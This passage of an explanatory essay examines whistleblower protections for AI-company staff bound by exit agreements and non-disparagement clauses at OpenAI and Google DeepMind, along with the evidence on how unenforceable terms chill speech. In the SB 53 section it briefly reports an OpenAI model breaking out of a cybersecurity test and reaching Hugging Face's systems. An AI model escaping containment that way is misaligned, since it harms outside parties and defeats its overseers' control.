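Wigand's second agreement with Brown & Williamson was probably a valid contract. The company gave up a lawsuit it could plausibly have won, and his duress claim depended on facts that are still unclear. But a court should have refused to enforce the agreement where it hid serious dangers to smokers. The court would probably have required him to keep ordinary commercial secrets, such as recipes and marketing plans, but let him discuss what the company knew about the harm its cigarettes did. He could not have been confident of that in 1993, because a judge would have decided what he was allowed to disclose only after he had spoken.

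A former employee's promise not to disparage OpenAI was probably unenforceable if they had signed only to keep vested units. The company's contract already offered them those units in exchange for a release of claims, and OpenAI gave them nothing more for their silence. The release was more likely to be enforceable, so a former employee who had signed would probably have been free to criticise OpenAI but not to sue it over an old grievance.

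An employee who refused to sign anything was in a riskier position, because Ainslie did the same and lost his payment. The employee's best reply would have been that OpenAI never offered a plain release. Courts can excuse a condition when the company prevented the employee from meeting it, and they dislike forfeitures out of proportion to the fault. An employee who sent in a plain release within the 60 days would have had a much better case, but hardly anyone would have known to do that without a lawyer.

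Winning back the units wouldn't have guaranteed a chance to sell them. A critic left out of a tender offer would have had to prove that OpenAI had used its discretion in bad faith.

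## Disclosures that no agreement can forbid

A former employee who has signed a valid promise of silence may still have a legal right to report certain things to certain people. Lawyers call such a report a protected disclosure. Congress and the states have created these rights one subject at a time, often after a scandal, so a former employee might be free to tell one official what she knows but liable for telling a newspaper.

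### Reports to the securities regulator

The best-developed American right of this kind covers reporting fraud on investors. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other investments, to pay whistleblowers. A whistleblower whose report leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive between 10% and 30% of what the government collects.

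Companies could have used their own contracts to undermine this programme, so the SEC introduced Rule 21F-17 in August 2011. The rule's text, published in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, begins: "No person may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible violation. Even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such a report breaks the rule, except where the agreement covers certain information about a client's legal representation.

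The rule protects any individual, so it covers former staff as well as current ones. But it protects only what they tell the SEC about possible violations of securities law. Suppose Dana's company told investors that it tests every product for three months, and she knows it tested the latest one for a week. She can report that to the SEC as a possible fraud. If the company never told investors anything about testing, the one-week test probably falls outside the SEC's authority, even if the product is dangerous.

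The SEC enforces the rule with fines and orders, and a former employee can't normally sue under it. Dodd-Frank lets whistleblowers sue a retaliating employer to get their job back and recover double their lost pay, but in Digital Realty v. Somers (2018) the US Supreme Court limited that right to people who have already reported to the SEC. These remedies are also better suited to someone who has lost a job than to someone who has left and then loses equity.

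Many of the agreements the SEC has penalised explicitly allowed staff to talk to it but made them give up any reward for doing so. BlueLinx, a building-products distributor in Atlanta, added such a waiver to all its severance agreements in mid-2013. According to the SEC's *Company Paying Penalty for Violating Key Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2016), departing staff had to waive whistleblower awards or risk losing their severance and other benefits. BlueLinx paid $265,000 and agreed to rewrite its agreements and try to contact former staff who had signed since the whistleblower protection rule took effect.

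A company can impede a report it expressly allows by having the employee waive any award for making it. Suppose Dana thinks there is one chance in 20 that her report will lead to a $10 million penalty. Her award would be between $1 million and $3 million, so its expected value is $50,000 to $150,000, which might justify the risk to her career. If she has waived the award, she faces the same risk with no prospect of payment.

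In the SEC's view, the rule also covers private companies. They too sell securities to investors and can defraud them. In September 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, agreed to pay $225,000 over separation agreements that required employees to waive whistleblower awards. The SEC (2023) quoted a regional director warning "both private and public companies" against discouraging staff from talking to the agency.

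In the same month, the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million, partly because it had released deferred pay to departing staff only if they stated that they had filed no complaints with any government agency. This case is closer to OpenAI's because both companies used compensation from employees' time there as leverage. But D. E. Shaw's required statement was much more obviously aimed at regulators than OpenAI's required promise not to criticise the company.

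The SEC continued to bring cases after that. Davis Polk's *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies* reports that the companies settled in September 2024 for more than $3 million combined. It also describes a subtler kind of forbidden term, which prevents staff from volunteering confidential information to an agency by letting them share it only when a law or court order requires it.

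Enforcement then slowed for a while. On 22 May 2026 the SEC penalised Foot Locker, the shoe retailer, for having about 148 departing staff, many of them senior, waive whistleblower awards in return for severance. Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) calls this the first such case under the agency's current chair, Paul Atkins. The penalty was $148,000, or about $1,000 for each of those staff, which is a very small sum for a large company.

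The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) found a violation even though the agency acknowledged that it knew of no case in which the company had enforced the term or anyone had kept quiet because of it. In a similar case, OpenAI could not defend itself simply by pointing out that it had never cancelled anyone's vested units.

It is uncertain how much of this would survive a challenge in court. Troutman Pepper Locke point out that every company in these cases has settled, so no judge has decided whether the contested terms impede whistleblowers. National Law Review's *Does SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend to Any Person* raises a broader doubt about who the rule can bind. Congress gave the SEC power to write rules for the whistleblower programme, and a company might argue that this doesn't include power over everyone's private contracts. But few companies will spend millions on lawyers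 to make that argument when the fine is only a few hundred thousand dollars.

### The complaint about OpenAI

In June 2024, the month after Piper's reports, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the company's agreements. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote on 1 July to Gary Gensler, then the agency's chair. The Washington Post obtained the letter from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has worked on whistleblower law for decades.

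Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) summarises the accusations. OpenAI allegedly used non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC, and required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. It also allegedly made them keep the agreements secret and waive whistleblower awards. The letter asked the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, fine the company for each improper one and make it tell past and current staff about their rights.

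These claims are hard to judge because the whistleblowers' exhibits are not public. The release that Piper published let former staff give information to government agencies, which seems to contradict at least the first accusation. But the complaint may have concerned older documents, or the agreements staff signed when they joined. Such an exception would not refute the accusation about awards, because Foot Locker's agreements also let people talk to the SEC and still broke the rule.

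OpenAI answered mainly by describing what it had already changed. A spokesperson said that the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency, and that it had voided its non-disparagement terms in May, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Neither point quite meets the complaint. An internal policy is little comfort to someone who has left and has only the contract to go by, and as KBR and Foot Locker discovered, a company can face a penalty for terms it has already dropped or agreed to drop. (KBR, an engineering contractor, was the SEC's first case under the rule, in 2015.)

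Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask for the revised agreements. He also asked how often staff had sought permission to talk to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023. Requests for permission would suggest that staff thought they needed it. His office had already requested records twice in July and had not received them.

Five other senators had asked in July whether OpenAI would also give up less direct penalties, such as keeping critics out of tender offers. The company replied that it would not cancel vested units, but it did not answer the question about tender offers. It also promised not to enforce non-disparagement agreements, though NDTV reported that the promise had exceptions.

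Nothing public suggests the complaint led to a penalty. Kohn said in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to it, but agencies respond to many complaints that go no further. If Foot Locker was the first case of this kind under Atkins, the SEC had not brought one against OpenAI in his first year. The SEC may have investigated and closed the matter quietly, or decided that a company that had already released most of its former staff was a poor target.

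Even a victory would have left most safety concerns outside the rule. The Post had reported that OpenAI squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4 Omni model into a week, despite its 2023 safety pledge to the White House. OpenAI denied cutting corners. An employee who thought the testing was inadequate could have taken that concern to the SEC only by arguing that the company had misled investors about the testing.

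### Talking about working conditions

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects the right of most private-sector employees to act together to improve their pay and conditions, whether or not they have a union. This includes discussing these subjects with each other, journalists and the public.

In McLaren Macomb (2023), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, applied it to severance agreements. A Michigan hospital had permanently laid off 11 unionised workers and offered them money for signing agreements that barred them from disparaging the hospital or disclosing the terms. The board held that the hospital broke the law just by offering agreements with such broad restrictions, whether or not it ever enforced them, because the restrictions could discourage workers from exercising their rights.

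This decision could have mattered a good deal at OpenAI. A researcher who supervises nobody is generally an employee under the Act, even on a very high salary, and the threat to vested equity was a matter of pay. Warning new colleagues about it is the sort of speech the Act protects. OpenAI's release made an exception for certain rights under labour law, but departing researchers would have had to work out for themselves that the exception let them describe an agreement they had just promised never to mention.

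A warning about dangerous technology is less likely to be protected than a complaint about working conditions. In 1953 the US Supreme Court ruled that a television station could fire technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning their labour dispute with it. By analogy, a researcher who says that overwork is causing safety tests to fail has a better claim to protection than one who says that the company is building something nobody can control.

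Wigand would have had no such protection. The Act excludes supervisors, and as head of a large department he was certainly one. The courts have also excluded managers who make company policy. The rationale is that an employer needs the loyalty of the people who run its business. But those people often know the most about what the company is hiding, so a law that protects a laboratory assistant but not the head of research does little to inform the public about cigarettes.

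The decision has also lost some of its force. A federal appeals court enforced the order against the hospital without endorsing all of the board's reasoning. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance for its regional offices to apply the decision broadly. At the start of 2026 the board had two Republican members and one Democrat. By custom it overturns a precedent only with three votes, so the decision was more likely to go unenforced than to be overturned right away.

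The National Labor Relations Board can order an employer to withdraw unlawful terms and tell staff that it has done so, but it can't fine the employer. It can act only if someone files a charge within six months, which is harder when the agreement is secret.

### Harassment and other unlawful acts at work

The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 covers only sexual harassment and assault. It stops employers from enforcing a promise of silence about either if the person made the promise before the dispute arose. The Act protects anyone who made such a promise, including managers, and they can speak to anyone. Its only remedy is that a court won't enforce the promise.

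Because of its timing rule, the Act does little for most people who sign separation agreements. If Dana promised silence on her first day at work and a manager later harassed her, she can speak about it. If she complained about the harassment and then signed a severance agreement, the dispute came first and the Act doesn't help her. Sarah Wynn-Williams's dispute with Facebook probably also came before her separation agreement, since the company had already investigated her supervisor when she left.

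Since January 2022, California has not allowed separation agreements to stop former employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. These include harassment, discrimination and any other conduct the employee has reason to believe is unlawful. A non-disparagement clause that limits what employees can say about working conditions must state this exception in roughly the words of the statute. An employer that leaves it out breaks the law, and the employee can complain to the state's civil rights agency or sue.

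California's rule, unlike the SEC's, doesn't limit whom an employee can tell. A former OpenAI employee with good reason to think the company was breaking employment law could have told a journalist, whatever the release said. The company could still have protected its trade secrets, and different rules would have applied if the release had settled a claim the employee had already filed.

The statute concerns unlawful acts "in the workplace", and it's unclear how broad that phrase is. It covers unpaid overtime. It may not cover a false statement to a regulator about a model's abilities, because that happens at work but mostly affects people outside. An employee who merely thinks the company's leaders are reckless has no unlawful act to report.

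### California's law on frontier AI

Most of these laws protect employees only if they suspect that someone has broken another law. This is a particular problem in AI, where legislators have regulated relatively little of what worries people. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Daniel Kokotajlo, argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

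California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly addresses them. It applies to companies that train the largest AI models, measured by the amount of computing used. These companies may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or retaliate against one who reports it. Covered employees can report such a danger even if it breaks no law. They can also report violations of SB 53 itself, which requires developers to publish safety plans and tell the state about serious incidents.

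The threshold for a catastrophic risk is very high. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put it at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. They discuss the OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An engineer who had seen this coming could have relied on this part of SB 53 only with reason to believe that the danger could reach that scale, and a break-in at one company might well have seemed serious but not catastrophic.

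The law also covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may leave out a programmer who happens to find something alarming. That programmer could still report a suspected breach of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, but not a danger that broke no rule. Covered employees can't go to the press, but they can speak to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company who supervise them or can address the problem.

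SB 53 doesn't mention former employees or equity. Someone who signed exit papers on their last day could argue that they were still an employee and that the contract was therefore forbidden. Someone who signed a month later would have a weaker case. If a company cancelled the equity of a former safety researcher who had written to the attorney general, it could argue that the law protects only current employees. A judge might reject this, since the law would achieve little if companies could wait until people left and then punish them. But someone deciding whether to risk most of their savings would want more certainty.

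A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask a judge for an emergency order and recover legal fees. Once they show that their report contributed to the company's decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway. This helps employees substantially, because employers rarely write down that they are punishing a whistleblower. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a court might also find it difficult.

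### The suit against xAI

Devin Kim's lawsuit shows how an AI engineer has to frame a safety complaint when no AI law applies. Kim joined Elon Musk's xAI in 2024 and was soon promoted to a leadership role. He says co-founder Jimmy Ba rejected the safety measures he proposed for the company's chatbot, Grok, and fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was to give a presentation on AI safety.

Kim sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the claims as retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law but does not name a statute. Such retaliation claims are usually based on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected violations to the government or to their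 superiors. A wrongful discharge claim allows someone to sue an employer that dismissed them for a reason that violates a public policy found in existing law. SB 53 took effect more than three months after Kim's dismissal, so it is unlikely to help him.

This probably explains why Kim alleges in his suit that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". His examples range from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. A safety researcher would fear such weapons whether or not a statute mentioned them, but Kim's legal claim is much stronger if he was warning about future crimes. xAI may answer that he was predicting violations, not reporting them. His case is also about losing a job, and the report mentions no exit agreement or threat to his equity. A win wouldn't necessarily help people who left voluntarily and signed a promise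 of silence.

### The federal bill

Grassley introduced a broader remedy in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and contractors throughout the AI industry, whatever their job. They could report anything they reasonably believed to be a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

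The phrase about danger matters most because it doesn't require anyone to have broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal employees have worked under the same standard for decades, and that courts have not read it to require a catastrophe. They also say that most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York is an exception.

The bill would protect reports to a regulator, the attorney general, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company who could deal with the problem. An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided the case within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights and remedies or force the employee into private arbitration first, as OpenAI's release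 did.

The bill would also forbid retaliation in the terms of "post-employment", which SB 53 does not mention. Suppose Dana works on AI, leaves with her 2,000 vested units, and tells a senator about a specific danger to the public. If the company then cancels her units, she has no lost wages to double, but she could claim the $200,000 the units were worth. She would also have a reasonable argument if the company shut her out of a tender offer, although those damages would be harder to calculate.

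However, the bill would not have dealt directly with what OpenAI did. It would have protected people who had made a report, whereas OpenAI threatened people who refused to sign. If Dana had nothing to report yet and declined to give up her right to criticise the company, she could lose her units without the company retaliating against her for a protected act. She would know that signing couldn't stop her from going to Congress later, but she would still have to choose between her units and her freedom to speak to everyone else.

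The bill is still with the Senate committee that received it in 2025, according to PolicySoup's legislative tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that this was the protections' best chance of a vote. As of early December, the amendment still appears to be only a proposal. If the protections do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to start again.

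Other proposals could weaken these protections. A House draft from June 2026 would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, wrote to Altman with Elizabeth Warren in 2024 about OpenAI's exit terms. A Senate draft would also override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Whether either draft would remove SB 53's whistleblower rules depends on whether those rules count as AI law or employment law, which the drafters should settle in advance.

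The Senate draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies. This could help whistleblowers indirectly, because carelessness that is now alarming but legal would violate federal law, and many existing laws protect people who report violations.

### The European approach

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, a general law that member states have turned into national rules, covers current and former workers and shareholders. They can report breaches of EU law in many fields, including product safety and consumer protection, and no agreement can waive their rights. If someone suffers financially after making a report, the employer has to prove that it acted for a reason other than the report. National law determines the compensation.

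Since August 2026 these protections have also applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose. An employee who reports a developer for ignoring such a risk may therefore be reporting a breach of the law, whereas an employee in the United States would have no breach to report.

The Directive can also protect someone who goes to the press. They must normally report to the authorities first, and can speak publicly if nobody takes appropriate action within about three months. They can skip that step if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that the authorities would punish them or conceal the evidence.

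A researcher at OpenAI's Dublin office could probably rely on these rules. A researcher in San Francisco, with a contract under American law and equity in a Delaware company, would find it much harder to do so, even if the model they were worried about was sold across Europe.

### Testimony and the remaining gap

Under an older principle, a promise to a former employer doesn't excuse a witness from obeying a subpoena, which is a formal order to testify or produce documents. If it did, companies could avoid investigations by paying former employees to stay silent. The principle already applied in 1993, when Wigand was hoping that Congress would compel him to testify.

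Even so, a subpoena does not remove every risk. A company can ask a judge to restrict the questions or seal the answers, and the witness has to pay a lawyer during the dispute. Wigand risked going to jail for contempt when he testified in a Mississippi lawsuit in November 1995, because Brown & Williamson had already obtained a court order in Kentucky to keep him quiet.

Voluntary statements to Congress had much less protection. Threatening a witness to obstruct a congressional inquiry was already a crime, but no general law gave private-sector staff a right to approach Congress when doing so breached a contract. In April 1994 members of a House subcommittee pressed Philip Morris to release a former scientist, Victor DeNoble, from his secrecy agreement, which suggests that the law did not clearly override it. The company agreed, and he testified that month.

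The table shows how far the law itself would have protected someone who had signed the agreement in each case.

| Disclosure | Wigand, 1993 | OpenAI leaver, 2024 | OpenAI leaver, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a regulator | No specific statute; a judge might have refused to enforce the agreement | Yes, to the SEC about securities violations; elsewhere mainly about suspected illegality | As in 2024, plus catastrophic risks if SB 53 covers former staff |
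| To Congress, voluntarily | No general protection | No general protection | Unclear under SB 53; yes if the federal bill passes |
| Under subpoena | Mostly yes | Mostly yes | Mostly yes |
| To a journalist | No | Only on limited subjects, such as unlawful acts at work | As in 2024 |

In Wigand's case, Kentucky's whistleblower law protected only public employees, and the federal whistleblower laws of the time covered subjects such as pollution and nuclear safety. OpenAI's departing employees also had an exception in their release for giving information to government agencies. It may have gone further than the statutes because it let them do this without first identifying a law the company had broken.

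The largest gap, shown in the bottom row, is that American law gives almost no protection to a former employee who wants to tell the public about conduct that is dangerous but legal. Kokotajlo's concern was of this kind, since he did not accuse OpenAI of a crime. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would change that, because both protect only reports to officials or people inside the company.

There are decent reasons to protect disclosures to officials but not to the press. An official can check an accusation before it harms anyone, and can keep a secret that might help a criminal or a competitor. An employee who goes to a newspaper may have misunderstood what they saw, and the company may be unable to correct them without revealing more of its secrets. Nobody can take back the details of how to misuse a powerful model once they are published.

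But reporting to officials works best when they have the power to act, and they often lack it when the conduct is legal. When Wigand secretly helped the FDA in 1994, the agency was still working out whether it could regulate cigarettes. Legislators could have given it that power, but they had little reason to hurry while voters didn't know what Wigand knew.

A narrower law could avoid much of this problem by stopping companies from enforcing non-disparagement clauses against good-faith statements about public safety, while leaving confidentiality agreements in force except for reports to officials. A former researcher could then say on television that the company was taking unacceptable risks, but would still have to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo has roughly this much freedom only because he refused to sign.

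## How unenforceable terms still keep people quiet

A former employee may have a legal right to speak and still say nothing, because she doesn't know about the right or doesn't trust it to protect her. A chilling effect occurs when fear of the consequences keeps people from saying things they may lawfully say. Even a promise that no court would enforce can have this effect if the person who made it isn't sure it's unenforceable.

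### How a void promise deters people

Suppose Dana has signed a non-disparagement clause that a judge would strike down, and she wants to publish an article calling her old company careless. Whether the clause binds her depends on what the company gave her for signing and whether her subject falls under one of several exceptions, so an honest lawyer will tell her only that she would probably win.

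Winning a lawsuit also costs money, because in American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers. Suppose a former employee thinks publishing an article carries a 2% chance of a lawsuit that would cost her $150,000 to defend (both figures are invented). Her expected cost is $3,000 even if she is certain to win, and not many people would pay that much to publish an article.

If a company controls a former employee's severance or her access to tender offers, it can impose a loss on her without going to court. Its weak legal position then matters only if she has the money and patience to sue.

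Secrecy makes this worse. Dana would worry less if she knew that ten other people had signed the same clause, criticised the company and never heard from its lawyers. But if they also promised to keep the agreement secret, she can't find out what they signed. A colleague whose lawyer has told him the clause is void can't tell her so without revealing that the clause exists.

### Why "we never enforced it" proves little

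OpenAI's chief executive said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and Google has given a similar answer about one of its own clauses. Even if true, such statements show almost nothing about how many people kept quiet.

Of 100 former employees who have promised not to criticise a company, 20 might want to. The company would punish nobody if the clause frightened all 20 into silence, or if it frightened none of them and the company ignored what they said. It would be more useful to know how many people openly broke the promise than how many were punished. Twenty unpunished critics would be good evidence that the clause had little force. If there were no critics, the clause might have worked perfectly, or nobody might have had anything to say.

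Comparing people who signed with people who refused is a poor test of whether these terms keep people quiet, because those who expect to criticise a company have the most reason to refuse, as Daniel Kokotajlo did at OpenAI.

A better test is what happens when a new law or a company's decision releases everyone from the clause at once. If criticism then rises more among the people who were bound than among similar people who never were, the clause was probably suppressing it. This comparison can still mislead when a scandal prompted the change, since the scandal also gives former staff something to talk about and reporters a reason to call. Emails from the time would help, because a message turning down an interview because of the agreement is more convincing than someone's recollection after the agreement has become notorious.

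### What studies of non-compete clauses found

The largest body of evidence on unenforceable employment terms concerns non-compete clauses, in which an employee promises not to join a competitor after leaving. California and a few other states refuse to enforce these against ordinary employees, but employers there use them anyway. Any effect the clauses have on what people do in those states can't come from court enforcement.

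In 2014 Starr, Prescott and Bishara surveyed 11,505 American workers and job seekers. In *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* (2020), they estimated that about 18% were bound by a non-compete and 38% had agreed to one at some point. Only 10% had negotiated over their non-compete.

In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), the same team compared states that enforce non-competes with states that don't. In both, people with non-competes changed jobs less often, and those who did were more likely to avoid competitors. They didn't seem to search less or receive fewer offers overall. But when a competitor made them an offer, they often gave the clause as an important reason for declining it, even in states where it was unenforceable.

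*Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2018), an earlier version of that study, found that about 40% of employees said a non-compete had been a factor in turning down a competitor's offer. Those who believed that their employer would sue and that a court would enforce the clause were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of it. Whether employees saw their non-compete as a barrier was unrelated to how strictly their state actually enforced such clauses.

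Employees whose company had reminded them of the clause were also 39 points more likely to refuse an offer, and their own beliefs about the law mattered much less once Starr and colleagues took reminders into account. The reminders may not have caused the refusals, though, because a company is most likely to remind the employees it is afraid of losing, and they may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

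The survey is limited because it relies on what people said about their own decisions, and because companies don't hand out non-competes at random. A worker who knows trade secrets may be more likely both to have the clause and to stay for other reasons. Two-thirds of those who had ever signed a non-compete said it had never affected a decision to stay or leave, though many of them had probably never had an offer from a competitor.

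Prescott and Starr's *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (2022) examined what employees believe about non-competes. According to Daniel Barnhizer's review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, about 75% of employees in states that enforce non-competes thought the clauses were enforceable. About 70% of employees in states that don't enforce them mistakenly thought the same. A ban on enforcement had therefore made very little difference to what people thought the law was.

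Employers were partly responsible for employees' mistaken belief that unenforceable non-competes bound them. Among employees with an offer from a competitor, 71% of those whose non-competes were unenforceable had received a reminder about the clause, compared with about a third of similar employees elsewhere. A company that can't enforce the clause in court has more reason to rely on employees' fear of it. The belief also tends to last, because people who think they are bound search less for jobs at competing firms, where someone might have corrected them.

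Prescott and Starr then ran an experiment in which they told employees whether their non-competes were enforceable. The information changed what people believed and what they said they would do, but an unenforceable clause was still a factor in whether they would take a new job. Some may have feared being sued even if they would win, and others may have felt that they had given their word. If the same is true of promises of silence, telling former staff that the clause is void will free only some of them to speak.

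The pattern doesn't seem to be limited to employment. *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (Furth-Matzkin, 2019) reports experiments on lease terms that the law does not allow. Tenants tended to give up valid claims because of those terms.

### From changing jobs to criticising a company

California, Illinois and New Jersey passed laws to stop companies using confidentiality agreements to hide unlawful conduct such as harassment. Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr compared reviews on Glassdoor, where workers rate their employers anonymously, before and after those laws, using other states as a control. After the laws, workers in the three states posted more negative information about their employers.

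The most likely explanation is that many of them already had complaints but had kept quiet. But the laws followed the MeToo movement, which may have affected those states more than others. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of unenforceable terms, because the new laws changed both what courts would enforce and what employers could write.

None of this research can show how many AI researchers have kept quiet about safety. The 40% figure doesn't carry over, because deciding to take a job is too different from deciding to issue a warning. If a competitor offers Dana an extra $20,000 a year, she may well accept an expected legal cost of $3,000. Her article would earn her nothing, so a much smaller fear could stop her from publishing it. But someone who thinks lives are at stake might ignore a clause that would have kept them from changing jobs for money.

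It is also much easier to tell whether someone has joined a competitor than whether they have disparaged a company. Dana might avoid mild or mixed comments, or even a technical talk about a product's faults, because she can't tell what counts as disparagement. A lawyer can explain California's rule on non-competes in a sentence, but would need much longer to explain which criticisms a former employee may make.

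### Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

Staff involved in a dispute at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had made a lifelong promise not to criticise the company when they joined. No report mentions severance or vested equity that depends on keeping that promise, so the dispute helps show what a clause does without money attached.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military contracts and its cloud-computing deal with the Israeli government. She then criticised Google in public, although her contract forbade it. *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that a second researcher resigned that month over the military work, and that the departures led British colleagues to check their own contracts for the same clause.

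On 3 November the Washington Post reported that Google staff were protesting. IBTimes' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that the newspaper had read one employment contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. The promise in that contract had no end date, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of the Post's report. Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) adds that many staff had to sign the clause to get the job. Google hasn't disclosed how many people the clause binds.

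The two employees argued that AI is changing quickly and that the public often learns about its harms only when insiders speak. Dozens of their colleagues discussed the contracts on an internal messaging platform, where some alluded to George Orwell's *1984*. One of the two said that if the clause wasn't enforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

That conclusion may be too quick, because companies copy old clauses without much thought and this one may be partly enforceable. Staff who signed it on joining got a job in return, so they can't argue, as OpenAI's former staff could, that the company gave them nothing new for their silence. An English judge would have to weigh a former employee's right to free expression before ordering her to stop talking, but that doesn't by itself make the clause void.

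Google answered that it doesn't enforce the restriction against former employees and had recently removed the part covering them from contracts for new employees. A spokesperson said the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns.

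### Fear without an exit payment

Liguori had always been prepared to lose her job for her activism, but she told Breese (2026), in *'Nice face of the devil'*, that "being sued by Google is different". Google's parent, Alphabet, was worth around $3.5 trillion. In England the loser of a lawsuit usually has to pay most of the winner's legal costs, so if she had lost, she could have had to pay for some of Google's lawyers as well as her own.

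Uncertainty about the law and the cost of a defence therefore seem enough to frighten someone, even when the company isn't holding any of their money. They didn't silence Liguori, who told Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) that the limits people perceive differ from the real ones, and encouraged others to speak. But she knew much less about the real limits when she first spoke than in November, after an executive had told UK staff that Google would not use the clause against people who criticised it after leaving.

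The clause's effect on everyone else is harder to judge. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, wrote on X in October that staff were scared to speak about AI safety and warfare because of their contracts. Yet some of them apparently had to look up whether they had signed the clause, and a clause they had forgotten can't have kept them quiet. In the American survey, 8.8% of those who had ever signed a non-compete had at some point done so without realising it. Liguori's resignation may have reminded some colleagues of the clause and made them more nervous about it, even as she showed that they could defy it.

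Current employees also have other reasons to stay quiet. They could lose a well-paid job and any unvested shares if they attack Google, whatever their contract says about what they can do after they leave. Former employees would be a better test of whether the clause silences people. If many who left years ago start criticising Google now that it has promised not to enforce the clause, it was probably part of what kept them quiet, but nobody seems to have counted them yet.

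### The older contracts

Staff want Google to delete the clause from contracts they have already signed. They say an executive's statement still leaves them unsure what they can say.

They have a point, partly because accounts of Google's assurance differ. In some, Google says that it *does not* enforce the clause against former staff, which describes its practice so far. The A.V. Club reports that Google doesn't *plan* to enforce it, and Breese reports that it *will not*. Only Breese's version is clearly a promise, and even that doesn't help current employees, because it covers only what they say after leaving.

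Still, the assurance has some legal force. Under an English doctrine called promissory estoppel, a company that clearly promises not to use a contractual right may be unable to enforce that right against someone who relied on the promise. A former researcher who gives an interview because of Google's statement would have a credible defence. But a company can often withdraw such a promise for the future by giving reasonable notice, so the researcher might be protected for an interview given before the notice takes effect but not for a later one.

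If Google does not intend to enforce the clause against former staff, it would lose very little by giving it up. It wouldn't need to renegotiate each contract, since English law lets a company give up a right through a formal document called a deed without getting anything in return. Keeping the clause makes sense mainly if Google wants the option of using it in an extreme case or values the caution it produces, though Google may just not have done the paperwork yet.

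Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reported on 1 December that the company was looking to amend the older contracts retroactively. She interviewed Liguori and supporters of a union that hopes to represent 1,200 DeepMind staff in London but doesn't quote Google on the plan, so the company may not have committed to it. Liguori also told her that no other leading AI laboratory had such a restrictive clause, though OpenAI's former promise also lasted for life.

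### What UK law makes void

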